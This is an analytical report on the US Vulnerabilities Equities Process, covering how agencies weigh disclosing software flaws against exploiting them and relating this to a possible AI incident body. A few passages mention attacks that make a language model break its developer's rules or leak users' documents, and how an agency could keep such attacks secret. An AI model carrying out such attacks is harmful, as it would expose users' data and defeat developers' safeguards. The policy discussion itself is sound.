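# The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and the conflict between defence and exploitation in security agencies

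## Why some agencies both fix and exploit software flaws

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is how United States government agencies decide what to do about a flaw in a computer product that its maker does not know about. They can disclose the flaw to the maker so that it can repair the product, or retain it, keeping it secret so that spies, soldiers or police can use it to get into other people's systems. Each agency's stake in that choice is called its "equity". The National Security Agency (NSA) has a stake in both options because it intercepts foreign communications and also protects American government systems.

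### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that someone could use to break in, disrupt it or read what they should not. Suppose a programmer at a company that makes office routers, the boxes that pass traffic between a building and the internet, forgets to check the length of incoming messages. The router works, and a few hundred thousand offices buy one. Two years later, somebody notices that an overlong message spills into the part of the memory that holds instructions, and that a carefully built one can make the router run the sender's commands. The flaw, which is in every router the company has sold, is now a zero-day, meaning that the maker does not yet know about it and no patch exists. To use the flaw, somebody has to write code that builds such a message. This code is called an exploit, and others can copy, buy or steal it.

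Many security researchers who find a flaw practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker first and the public only after there has been time for a fix. A fix can take from a few days to several months. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days, while the researchers who found Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors, waited seven months. Finders who prefer money can sell flaws to brokers on the grey market, who resell them to governments and other hackers.

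Once the maker learns of a flaw, its engineers write a patch, which every owner then has to install. Many are slow to do so, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. Some products never get a patch. Healey (2016), a Columbia University researcher who spent six months with his students interviewing people involved in the VEP, mentions a Cisco firewall so obsolete that Cisco will not repair it. An office is safe from the flaw only once it installs the patch, which may be long after the maker learned of the problem.

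Governments also learn of software flaws through their own research, purchases, intelligence work and reports from third parties, according to Mozilla (2017), the maker of the Firefox browser. An agency that learns of the router flaw in any of these ways can report it to the router's maker, as the researcher does, or keep it secret and write an exploit.

### One agency, two missions

The NSA, which President Truman created in 1952, has two missions. The better known is signals intelligence, the collection and reading of foreign communications. The other, which the agency long called information assurance, is to keep outsiders from doing the same to the United States. Until about 2016, each mission had its own directorate.

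For decades, defence and exploitation hardly affected each other. In the Second World War, the Allies broke Enigma, the German cipher machine, without weakening the American machine, SIGABA, because the two were separate designs. The Soviet Union also used its own communications technology, so, as Healey points out, breaking it put no American company at risk. The internet ended that separation. Americans and their adversaries now buy the same operating systems, phones and routers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, gives the example of a flaw in a Juniper router, which endangers any network that uses one, whether in the United States or Iran.

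For example, the United States and Israel designed the computer worm Stuxnet to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. It spread through several zero-days, including a basic flaw in Windows. While that flaw stayed unpatched, millions of machines around the world were open to attack, according to a Wired report that EFF (2015) quotes.

The conflict is sharp because a patch goes to every customer, including the agency's targets. An agency can partly avoid the conflict by quietly shielding some systems while leaving the flaw in place. Admiral Michael Rogers told the Senate in 2014 that when the NSA withholds a vulnerability, it tries to find other ways to reduce the risk to national security systems and other US systems. This is easiest on networks the government runs. It is hard to see how the agency could do as much for a hospital without telling someone there what to look for.

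Most of the difficulty goes away when a product is not shared. Healey gives the example of a flaw in the Russian S-400 air defence system, which the NSA or the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could keep without consulting anyone on the defensive side. Like the NSA, the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) have an interest in using flaws, while the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Energy mostly want them fixed. The Department of Homeland Security also leans towards fixing them, but it has law enforcement branches of its own.

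People who know the work disagree about how much weight defence should get. Mike Tanji, a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, has argued that intelligence agencies should not put the security of the internet above their missions. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who are also critics of the process, see no clear evidence that Russia and China use the same zero-days as the United States. If they do not, disclosure deprives the United States of a source without affecting its rivals' tools. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, told Healey that the process exists for "checks and balances" and not to get the most out of the agency. Inglis's argument seems stronger than Tanji's, because if an intelligence agency puts its own mission first, that is a good reason to involve others in the decision. Aitel and Tait's point is harder to dismiss, and its strength depends on how often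 outsiders find the same flaw.

### Nobody but us

The NSA's answer to that worry is NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", the judgement that only one's own agency can exploit a given flaw. If that judgement is right, leaving the flaw open does not put the hospital at risk, because no one else can get in through it.

Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, has explained the reasoning with a weakness in encryption that takes "four acres of Cray computers in the basement" to exploit. If no other country has those computers, he thought, the agency has no legal or ethical duty to have the weakness patched and can properly use it. Other flaws may take rare skill to exploit, or access to networks that other countries lack. Much of the world's traffic crosses territory or cables that the United States and its closest allies control. Healey found that the NSA was more likely to keep a flaw secret if it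 judged that others could not exploit it.

The idea is weak because it depends on a forecast of what other people will be able to do. Rivals buy computers and train mathematicians, and a leaked NSA memo from 2012 warned that other states were honing their skills. The idea applies poorly to flaws bought on the grey market, because the seller knows the flaw and may sell it again. A lack of skill can also stop people from finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, but not from running a finished exploit once it gets out, as the NSA's EternalBlue did in 2017.

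### How the process came about

In the early 2000s the NSA decided internally whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. It compared the intelligence it would gain with what it stood to lose, and its director made the decision. The first step towards a wider process came on 8 January 2008, when President George W. Bush signed a top-secret order on protecting computer networks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-54* (2008) contains no rule for choosing between disclosure and secrecy in the parts now public. In paragraph 49, Bush gave five senior officials 120 days to produce a joint plan for using "offensive capabilities to defend U.S. information systems". According to Mozilla, the officials noted in that plan that a newly found vulnerability could serve both offence and defence, and they recommended a process to settle the competing claims. That process became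 the VEP.

A working group under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, then wrote the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015). The policy took effect in February 2010, but the public first saw it five years later. It required agencies to submit any flaw that was "both newly discovered and not publicly known" and to keep it from outsiders until the review was over. Older flaws were exempt, although agencies were supposed to volunteer the especially dangerous ones. The NSA's defensive directorate ran the secretariat and was told to stay neutral. It had until the end of the next working day to pass a submission to the other agencies. Their technical experts discussed it and made a recommendation to the Equities Review Board, a committee of senior officials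 who decided by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote.

Healey reports that the NSA also chaired the board, and that nobody periodically reviewed the flaws it retained. The policy is less clear on the second point, since it required the secretariat to record when each vulnerability was "up for review". If there was a rule for such reviews, it may have been redacted.

The process made little difference at first because the agencies barely used it. A former staff member of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, told Healey that the VEP "was dormant" after 2010 and that the NSA carried on with its internal procedure, without formally including anyone else. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question*, a doctoral dissertation by Polley (2022), quotes an interviewee who saw the VEP as one item on a long list of things to restart. It became a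 higher priority only after two public embarrassments.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents. President Obama then appointed a panel of outside experts, the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, to review the agency's activities. Its report that December, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), advised that the government should generally ensure that zero-days are "quickly blocked". The panel would have allowed an exception only "in rare instances", for a short time, for high-priority intelligence and after senior officials from all the departments concerned had reviewed it. It also wanted National Security Council staff to manage the process. Obama accepted the advice in January 2014, but hardly anyone knew because the new policy was classified.

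In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of the world's web servers relied on. Attackers could use the flaw to steal the data that the encryption was meant to protect. On 11 April Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and had used it. The NSA, the White House and the Director of National Intelligence all denied this. In its denial, the Director's office disclosed that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process existed.

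In a fuller statement on 28 April, *Heartbleed* (Daniel, 2014), the White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel wrote that disclosure is usually in the national interest and that a "huge stockpile" of secret flaws would not be. But disclosing a flaw can also mean losing intelligence that would stop a terrorist attack or reveal worse flaws that hackers already have. Daniel listed nine questions for any agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret. Several concern how widely the vulnerable system is used, how much harm an enemy or a criminal could do, and whether the government would notice. Others concern how badly the agency needs the intelligence, whether it could get it another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. Daniel wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules", which leaves officials more discretion than the panel's "rare instances" would have.

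Daniel also took over the chair of the Equities Review Board from the NSA, which kept the secretariat. Accounts differ on whether this changed the agency's existing practice. Rogers testified that the NSA had always favoured disclosure. Hayden, in an email to Healey, broadly agreed but acknowledged that earlier decisions might have "trended toward offense".

Healey estimated that the government retained dozens of flaws a year before 2014 and fewer than ten a year afterwards. His high confidence in the second figure seems too high, because it relies heavily on one leak about a single year, probably 2015, when officials reportedly kept about two of the roughly 100 flaws they reviewed. The NSA said it had historically disclosed 91 percent of flaws, but that figure covers only those that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States.

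The text of the policy became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued for it in July 2014, having requested it under the Freedom of Information Act that May. By EFF's account, the government first argued that the process was too secret to release even a word, although officials had been describing it to reporters. In September 2015 the government released a heavily redacted copy. It had blacked out every reference to "offensive" use, on the ground that merely admitting to such use could seriously damage national security, but it restored many of those passages in January 2016. *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. National Security Agency et al* (Seeborg, 2016), the federal judge's ruling, let the remaining redactions stand. The 2010 policy stayed in force until the White House published a new charter in November 2017.

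### The same choice for reports about AI

An AI incident body is an organisation that receives reports of AI failures, model vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, and coordinates the response. A model vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model, or in the system around it, that lets someone make it act against its developer's or user's intentions. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause serious harm if misused, such as finding and exploiting zero-days. The body would check each report, take it to the developer and warn others who run the same model. It would also need a host, meaning an institution that houses, funds or directs it. A national security agency is a plausible host because it has cleared staff, secure buildings and long experience of attacks, but it might also want to exploit the flaws reported to it. For example, it could use a flaw that makes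 a popular model reveal its users' documents to read a foreign ministry's files. Telling the developer would help protect a hospital that uses the same model, but the agency would lose its access once the flaw was fixed.

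## How the US process decides whether to disclose a flaw

The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, usually called the charter and dated 15 November 2017, contains the current rules. It is public except for one classified annex. An agency that learns of a flaw submits it with a recommendation, other agencies can object, and the Equities Review Board decides. The rules apply to all federal agencies and their contractors. They cover commercial products, open-source software, programs that agencies build for their own use, and the control systems that run power and water plants.

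### Which flaws enter the process

A flaw enters the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means that the government learned of it after 16 February 2010, when the earlier policy took effect, though agencies may still submit older flaws. New information about a zero-day also counts, so a flaw that an agency found in 2008 could presumably enter if the agency later learned something important about it.

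A flaw is "publicly known" if the maker is aware of it or if anyone can read about it, for example on a website or in a trade journal. Suppose an NSA analyst finds the flaw in the office router from the previous section, which runs a stranger's commands when it receives an overlong message. If the maker doesn't know about the flaw, the NSA has to submit it. But if a customer reported it to the maker last year and the maker has done nothing, the flaw is outside the process, and the NSA can use it without consulting the other agencies, even though every router is still open to attack. This makes some sense, because the government has nothing to tell the maker, but the router's other owners still don't know about the flaw. The charter also exempts several categories of flaw, some of which are listed in the classified annex.

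### Who takes part

The Equities Review Board has ten members:

- the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Department of the Treasury
- the Department of State
- the Department of Justice, including the FBI
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the Secret Service
- the Department of Energy
- the Department of Defense, including Cyber Command and both the defensive and the intelligence sides of the NSA
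- the Department of Commerce
- the CIA

Other agencies can join the discussion of a particular flaw if they show they have an equity in it. The Department of Health and Human Services could ask to take part in the router case because hospitals use the router. But it would first have to hear about the case, and the secretariat notifies only the contacts that participating agencies have named.

The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. The charter does not specify how large a majority is needed, whether each department has one vote, or what happens in a tie. If each member had one vote, the four with an obvious interest in using flaws (Defense, Justice, the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence) would have as many votes as the four that lean towards fixing them (Commerce, the Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security). State and the budget office could then decide a close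 vote. This grouping is only approximate, because Defense also has its own networks to protect.

National Security Council staff coordinate the process so that no single agency leads it. The White House cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", serves as VEP Director and is responsible for making sure agencies follow the policy.

As the secretariat, the NSA receives submissions, passes them to the other agencies, helps the two sides talk and records what the board decided and when. The charter requires the secretariat to be "neutral and independent", although it works under the Secretary of Defense. The VEP Director could move the job to another agency if that agency's head agreed.

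The NSA can have several roles in the same case. It may have found the flaw and want to use it, it has a voice on the board through the Department of Defense, and it handles the paperwork as the board's secretariat. If another agency finds a flaw in encryption the NSA has approved, the NSA takes over the flaw and submits it. The secretariat has no vote of its own, so the conflict is less serious than when the NSA chaired the board. But the period before the first deadline starts only when the secretariat acknowledges a submission, and the charter sets no deadline for the acknowledgement.

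### From submission to release

A submission describes the flaw, identifies the affected products and recommends disclosing or retaining the flaw. Each agency that claims an equity then has to agree or disagree with the recommendation. If they all agree, the board only has to ratify it. If one disagrees, technical experts from the submitting agency try to reach an agreement with it, and if they fail, they draw up options for the board.

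| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that learned of the flaw | "As soon as is practicable" |
| Notification | The NSA, as secretariat | 1 business day after it acknowledges the submission |
| Claims of equity | Other agencies | 5 business days |
| Discussion, if an agency disagrees | Experts from the agencies in dispute, with the secretariat | 7 business days |
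| Decision | Equities Review Board | None, but the board meets monthly, or sooner if necessary |
| Objection to the decision | Any agency with an equity | 5 business days |
| Appeal | National Security Council | None |
| Release to the maker | The submitting agency, or another that it chooses | 7 business days, "when possible" |
| Reassessment of a retained flaw | Equities Review Board | Every year |

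Suppose first that the NSA recommends disclosing the router flaw and everyone agrees. This is quite possible, since Healey and Daniel (2026) write in *After the Flood* that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the maker. The secretariat acknowledges the submission on a Monday and notifies the other agencies on Tuesday. They have until the following Tuesday to respond. If the board ratifies the recommendation that day, the NSA should tell the maker by Thursday of the week after, 13 business days after the acknowledgement. The charter provides for a shorter timeline when agencies agree, but if the case has to wait a month for the board's next meeting, the total is about seven weeks. The maker's engineers can start on a patch only after the NSA tells them about the flaw.

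Suppose that the NSA wants to keep the flaw and Commerce objects. Notification and responses again take up to six business days, and the experts' discussions take up to seven more. The case then waits for the board, which votes to disclose. This decision is preliminary, and the NSA has five business days to object. If it does, the dispute goes to the National Security Council's ordinary procedure for settling disagreements between departments. The charter puts disclosure on hold until that stage ends but sets no deadline for it, so an appeal could last for months without anyone breaking a rule.

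Commerce could appeal too if it lost the vote, but the flaw would stay secret while the National Security Council considered the appeal. The public text also contains no rule against using a flaw during the review. Delay therefore helps the side that wants to retain the flaw, whichever side appeals. Holding off disclosure during an appeal is reasonable because the government cannot take a disclosure back, but it is harder to see why the appeal has no time limit when nearly every earlier step has one.

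Once the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it normally contacts the maker, because that agency is presumed to know the flaw best. The agency must then follow up with the maker and tell the secretariat if the maker refuses to fix the flaw or works too slowly for the level of risk. In that case, the government may take other steps to reduce the danger.

If the board decides to retain the flaw, it must review the case every year until the government discloses the flaw, the public learns of it or something else removes the risk. The older process may have had no such review, but a criminal could still find the flaw many months before the next one is due. If an agency discovers attackers using a retained flaw, the charter requires it to report this immediately, and discussion must start by the next business day. This rule only helps once somebody notices the attack, and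 it sets no deadline for finishing the discussion.

### The questions officials have to answer

Annex B of the charter groups the considerations for every decision into four categories. For example, suppose 300,000 offices use the router. Some are in American hospitals, and one belongs to a hostile government's weapons-buying agency, whose email the NSA can read by exploiting the flaw.

Defensive questions make up more than half of the list. Officials have to consider how widely people use the product, what access an attacker needs, whether the flaw alone can cause harm, and how likely attackers are to learn of it. They also consider how much users rely on the product's security, whether users can protect themselves without a patch, and whether anyone would detect an attack. For the router, most of the answers favour disclosure. An attacker needs only an internet connection and one message.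 Hospitals rely on the router to keep strangers away from patient records, and few of them would notice a break-in.

The answers to some of the defensive questions can favour retention, however. Officials have to estimate how likely attackers are to work out the flaw from the patch, and how many owners will install the patch. If 40 percent of the offices install it within a year, disclosure protects 120,000 offices but leaves 180,000 open to attackers who may have learned of the flaw by studying the patch. An official who cares only about defence could therefore have doubts about disclosure, although attackers might have found the flaw anyway, and without disclosure the slower offices would have no patch to install.

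**Intelligence, law enforcement and operational questions** concern what the government can do with the flaw. Officials consider how valuable it has been and might become, and whether it works against important targets, such as foreign militaries and hackers. They also ask whether the government could get the same benefit another way, and whether disclosure would expose a source or method. In the router case, the NSA might report that the emails revealed a secret missile purchase. An informant in the weapons-buying agency provides some of the same information, but months later. If the router's maker announced a patch, technicians at the weapons-buying agency might inspect their router and find signs of the NSA's intrusion.

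**Commercial and international questions** take up one line each. They concern what would happen to the government's relations with industry and with other countries if its knowledge of the flaw came out. The router's maker might stop cooperating with the government, and an ally whose ministries use the router might want to know why nobody warned it. The commercial question does not cover the sales the maker could lose.

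Annex B covers patching in more detail than the nine questions Daniel published in 2014, but leaves out his question about whether the agency could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. Officials can still raise that question because the annex's list is not exhaustive.

The charter gives no weights to these questions and no rule for turning the answers into a decision. Suppose break-ins through the router would cost its owners $500 million. An official at Commerce thinks there is a 20 percent chance that criminals will find the flaw within a year, so the expected cost of keeping it secret is $100 million. An official at the NSA puts the chance at 2 percent and the expected cost at $10 million. Even if they agreed on one number, they would still have to compare it with the value of knowing about a missile purchase, and the charter contains no method for doing that.

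The U.S. Government promises to use "repeatable techniques or methodologies" to compare benefits and risks, "to the extent possible and practical". It names prevalence, reliance and severity as examples of what to assess, but the public text contains no scale for measuring them, so an outsider cannot tell whether the board treats similar flaws alike. A fixed formula would probably be worse than having none, since it would make guesses about intelligence look more precise than they are, and agencies might adjust their estimates to get the result they want.

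### Options short of full disclosure

The board does not have to choose between telling the maker everything and telling nobody anything. The charter lists four other options.

The government can tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. In the router case, officials could advise hospitals to turn off remote administration, if that would block the dangerous messages. The advice would have to be specific enough for a busy technician to act on without leading an attacker to the flaw. It would also be hard to keep secret once thousands of hospitals had it.

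The board can also limit the government's own use of the flaw, for example by letting the NSA use it only against the weapons-buying agency. Each use gives a target a chance to notice the intrusion and copy the technique, so fewer uses mean less risk of losing control of it. But the hospitals remain just as exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently.

The government can also inform American and allied agencies at a classified level so they can protect their own networks. For example, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) allows the NSA's director to issue emergency orders to protect "national security systems", the government networks that handle military, intelligence and classified work. If some of those networks used the router, the director could order agencies to disconnect it, but a private hospital would not receive such an order.

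The last option is to inform the maker by "indirect means". The charter does not explain what this involves, but an agency might pass the information through an outside researcher. This option is the only one of the four likely to lead to a patch, and it would hide the government's role. It would suit officials who want the flaw fixed but worry about revealing how they found it.

Whatever the board decides, the submitting agency has to discuss with the other agencies measures to reduce the risk, but it does not have to adopt any of these measures.

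### The preference for disclosure and the case for exceptions

The charter's stated priority is the public's interest in cybersecurity. The government is supposed to serve that interest by disclosing a flaw unless it has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. The U.S. government says disclosure is clearly in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases".

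This language seems to put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to keep a flaw, but the procedure does little to enforce it. A recommendation to retain goes through the same steps as a recommendation to disclose. No rule requires the government to tell the maker about a flaw if the vote is tied or an appeal drags on. The effect of the presumption therefore depends on how seriously the board's members take it.

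Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended the process in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, a White House statement released with the charter. Joyce rejected the view that intelligence should always come first, but thought disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". Joyce argued that criminals and hostile states would keep finding and using flaws, while the United States would have given up a way to identify these attackers, gather evidence and disrupt their operations. Joyce added that many countries keep every flaw they find secret and that none, as far as Joyce knew, discloses them all.

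Disclosing a flaw is only partly like disarmament. A country that scraps its missiles leaves its enemy's intact, but a patch stops everyone from exploiting the flaw, including any rival already using it.

Like Aitel and Tait, Joyce doubted that US disclosures would often close the holes that adversaries use, because the government cannot see what those adversaries are finding. That conclusion does not follow, because although officials who cannot see their rivals' flaws cannot aim disclosures at them, they also cannot know that the overlap between the two sides' flaws is small. The argument also omits the protection a patch gives against attackers who would have found the flaw later.

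Joyce's argument is more convincing against a rule of disclosing every flaw, since some flaws in shared products may provide intelligence that agencies can't get any other way. But Obama's expert panel also allowed exceptions, so the serious disagreement is over how many there should be. Joyce predicted that journalists would write of "massive stockpiles" and denied that they existed, but he didn't give a number.

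### Whether the charter is still in force

The 2017 charter appears to still be in force. In April 2026, federal law (50 U.S.C. § 3316a) still defined the process by reference to the charter of 15 November 2017 "or any successor document". No successor seems to be public, but the government could have adopted one in secret, as it did when Obama changed the process in 2014.

Congress passed that section in 2019. It requires intelligence officials to report on the process, but it does not require the government to run the process and sets no test for disclosure. The charter is an executive branch policy, so a president could presumably rewrite or abandon it without asking Congress.

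Some of the institutions around the charter have changed. Under the charter, appeals follow a presidential memorandum of April 2017 on how the National Security Council works. By June 2026 the White House was setting up committees under a newer memorandum on the same subject, from January 2025, so appeals probably now follow that one. The June 2026 order refers to the Department of Defense as the Department of War, but the department keeps its seat on the board because the charter allows for name changes. The order rescinds two older directives on government networks, but not the charter.

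Healey and Daniel argue that AI will soon find many more vulnerabilities and that the government must change how it decides which ones to keep secret. Daniel ran the process under Obama, and officials reportedly reviewed about 100 flaws in one year of his tenure, or roughly eight for each monthly meeting. If AI tools found ten times as many, the board would have about 80 to decide each month, and any agency with an equity could contest each one.

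## Which flaws escape review, and who checks the process

Some flaws never reach the Equities Review Board. The agency that holds a flaw can leave it out because of a promise to whoever supplied it, because it is part of a "sensitive operation", or because the charter does not count it as a vulnerability. That agency is the first to judge whether any of these reasons applies, and outsiders can check very little of what it decides.

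### Promises to sellers and allies

The charter exempts a flaw from review if a broker sold it under a non-disclosure agreement or a foreign agency shared it under a memorandum of understanding. A seller would insist on a non-disclosure agreement if it wanted to sell the same flaw to other customers, according to the journalist Kim Zetter in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

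Suppose a broker offers the FBI the router flaw for $1 million, or for $200,000 if the broker can keep selling it. If the FBI takes the cheaper offer and signs the agreement, it can skip the review, even though other customers may already be breaking into the same routers. The exemption therefore removes the review where it would be most useful. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at EFF, complained in Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* that these agreements are "reportedly very common".

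One argument for the exemption is that a flaw loses most of its value once the maker patches it, so a broker would charge more, or refuse to sell, if the buyer might disclose it. If the FBI declined to buy, the broker could sell to someone else and the routers would be no safer. This argument applies to forced disclosure, but it is much weaker against a review, because an agreement could let American agencies discuss the flaw and protect their own networks without telling the maker. The FBI could ask for that term when it negotiates the contract, though it might have to pay for it.

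The exemption for foreign partners is easier to defend. An ally that tells the NSA about a flaw in confidence would probably stop sharing if the NSA might tell the software's maker, and the NSA would then know less about the dangers to American networks. Still, the flaw is just as dangerous to an American hospital as one the NSA found itself, and the ally has little reason to consider the hospital.

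### Sensitive operations

The details of the exemption for sensitive operations are in Annex C, which is classified. The exemption might cover a flaw that an agency is using in an operation too secret for most of the board's members to know about. Outsiders can't tell whether the exemption ends when the operation does, or how senior an official must be to approve it.

The charter contains two checks on exempted flaws. The agency must record them and report them to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many each agency has exempted. An official at Commerce might therefore hear that the CIA exempted 15 flaws last year, but not that one of them is in a router used by hospitals, and so would have no basis for objecting.

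### What the charter does not count as a vulnerability

The charter also leaves four kinds of problem out of the process altogether:

- a device that its owner has set up insecurely to make it easier to use or more reliable
- "Misuse of available device features that enables non-standard operation"
- misuse of engineering tools and scripts to change what a device does
- the discovery that a device has no security features by design

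Suppose an office router has a diagnostic feature that copies traffic to a technician's laptop, and an NSA analyst works out how to make it copy a ministry's email to the NSA. Because the programmers made no mistake, the NSA could call this misuse of a feature and never submit it for review. The exclusion is partly reasonable, since almost any feature can be misused and the board would have no time for anything else if agencies submitted every case. But the router's maker may not know that a stranger can use the feature this way, and could restrict it if told.

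The wording about device features matters for AI models because many attacks on them don't rely on a programming mistake. A language model accepts any text by design, and a carefully worded request may be enough to make it break its developer's rules. An agency that discovered such a request could class it as misuse of an available feature.

The opposite reading is also reasonable. For reports on the VEP, Title 50 of the U.S. Code defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in an information system, including a weakness in "internal controls". Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is arguably an internal control. The word "device" also suggests that the charter's drafters were thinking of routers and industrial equipment. But the agency that found the attack would choose between these readings before any other agency did, and if it chose the first reading, the others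 might never hear of the attack.

Dangerous capabilities more clearly fall outside the review process. A model that can find zero-days may be working as its developer intended, so an agency that discovered this ability would have no vulnerability to submit.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 Syed Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's locked iPhone 5c, and the Justice Department went to court to make Apple help unlock it. The department dropped the case in March 2016 because the FBI had bought another way to unlock the phone. Fortune (2016), citing unnamed sources, reported that the supplier was a foreign company. The Vindicator's *FBI says it won't disclose how it accessed locked iPhone* reported that James Comey, then the FBI's director, had suggested the price was more than $1 million. *The U.S. Government and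 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016) mentions a reported price in the six figures.

In April 2016 the FBI said it could not submit its method for unlocking an iPhone to the VEP. Amy Hess, its head of science and technology, said the FBI had bought the use of the method but not the rights to the technical details. GBH's *FBI Explains Why It Won't Disclose How It Unlocked iPhone* (2016) quotes her statement that the process "cannot perform its function without sufficient detail" about a vulnerability.

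Hess had a point, since the board could hardly have judged how likely others were to find a flaw that nobody there could describe. But the FBI lacked the details because it had agreed to buy the tool without them. According to Healey, Comey said the bureau did this to save money, and the contract's non-disclosure agreement barred it from learning more. If ignorance is a good enough excuse, any agency can avoid the board by buying tools it does not understand, however many people the flaw endangers. Chris Inglis, the former NSA deputy director, thought the FBI should have submitted the method.

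The FBI could also have submitted what it did know, such as which model of phone the method opened and what the supplier needed to open it. That would not have been enough for a full review, but the board could have considered telling Apple that a working attack on the iPhone 5c existed, and Apple's engineers would then have known where to start looking.

The harm in this case was probably small, because anyone using the method needed physical access to the phone, and Comey said that it did not work on newer models. The precedent is more worrying, because an agency could buy on the same terms a tool that breaks into hospital routers over the internet.

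### The Kaseya decryption key

In 2021 the FBI held back a key that could unlock the files of ransomware victims, rather than a software flaw. On 2 July REvil, a criminal group based in Russia, had used a flaw in Kaseya's software, which IT companies use to manage their clients' computers. The group locked the files of as many as 1,500 businesses and demanded $70 million for a key that would unlock them all. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, had to close hundreds of shops.

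That September, the Washington Post reported that the FBI had obtained the key by getting into REvil's servers but had kept it for almost three weeks. The bureau was planning an operation against the group and did not want to warn it. REvil went offline on 13 July, before the FBI could act, and Kaseya received the key on 21 July. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told senators that several agencies had made the decision together and that such keys need testing before victims can use them.

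The VEP did not apply to the key, which is not a vulnerability. It would not have applied to the flaw either, because Dutch researchers had reported it to Kaseya in April and the company was working on a patch.

An agency that retains a flaw exposes people to an attack that may never happen, whereas Kaseya's customers and their clients had already lost their files and were harmed by every day without the key. The FBI still had a reasonable case for waiting until REvil disappeared on 13 July, because a successful operation might have spared the group's next victims and the FBI could not have known that the group was about to disappear. The case for waiting another eight days is much weaker, unless testing the key took most of that time.

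No public rule comparable to the VEP's charter required officials to weigh the victims' losses against the operation, or set them a deadline. An AI incident body might also hold remedies, such as a filter that blocks an attack on a popular model. If the body's rules covered only flaws, its host could delay releasing the filter without breaking them.

### How many flaws the government keeps

The best-known figure comes from the NSA's *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015), which put the share of flaws the agency had released at "more than 91 percent". As the first section explained, this covers only some of the flaws the NSA finds. The rest of that group includes flaws that makers fixed before the NSA told them, so the NSA deliberately kept less than 9 percent. The period is also unclear, because the NSA described the figure as historical, but Admiral Rogers,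 its director, applied it to the previous year, according to Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015).

A percentage also doesn't show how many flaws there were. The security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the remaining 9 percent could be 1, 10 or 1,000 flaws. The percentage doesn't show how serious the flaws were either. Chaouki Bekrar, whose company Zerodium pays researchers for zero-days, wrote that reporting flaws nobody can exploit is "a cheap way to improve your reports stats".

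The most damaging objection is that the 91 percent figure doesn't show how long the NSA waited before disclosing each flaw. Current and former officials said the agency often uses a flaw for its own attacks before disclosing it (The Japan Times, 2015). A flaw the NSA used for three years before reporting would count the same as one it reported the day after finding it. The figure could therefore be accurate even if the agency left many people exposed for years.

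In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had reported a flaw to Microsoft in how Windows 10 checks digital signatures, which show who made a program. An attacker could forge a signature to make a malicious program look as if it came from a trusted company. Microsoft released a patch on 14 January and credited the NSA, which had not accepted public credit from the company before. The flaw was serious and Windows 10 was widely used, so Bekrar's suspicion does not fit every report the NSA makes. But this was a single case that the agency chose to publicise, and outsiders do not know how long the NSA had known about the flaw.

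In 2016, Healey estimated with moderate confidence that the government's whole stockpile of flaws was probably in the dozens. Healey had expected hundreds, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe*. Healey took the number of flaws the government kept each year and subtracted those it lost. The calculation assumed that the government used up about half of its flaws each year, that makers or other attackers found a quarter, and that half of any unused flaws would become useless within about 12 months. On these assumptions, it was hard to get a total above 50 or 60.

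The result depends heavily on how fast flaws become useless. Suppose the government kept 50 flaws a year from 2001 to 2013, the low end of one of Healey's ranges, and five a year from 2014 to 2016. If it lost half the stockpile each year, it would have had about 21 flaws left at the end of 2016. But Zetter cites a 2017 study by RAND, a research organisation, in which one set of flaws generally lasted seven years or more. If the government lost only a seventh of its stockpile each year, it would have had about 200 left. The real rate of loss was probably in between, because each use of a flaw risks giving it away. Healey's "dozens" is plausible, but the low hundreds are hard to rule out.

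Healey's other evidence is inconclusive. A leaked NSA catalogue listed 50 hacking capabilities, which fits the estimate, but not every capability needs a zero-day, and the catalogue may have been incomplete. The estimate also leaves out military systems and foreign products such as the Chinese TopSec firewall, and it relies on the leaked count from one year's reviews, which would not include any flaw that an agency had exempted.

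### What Congress and the public learn

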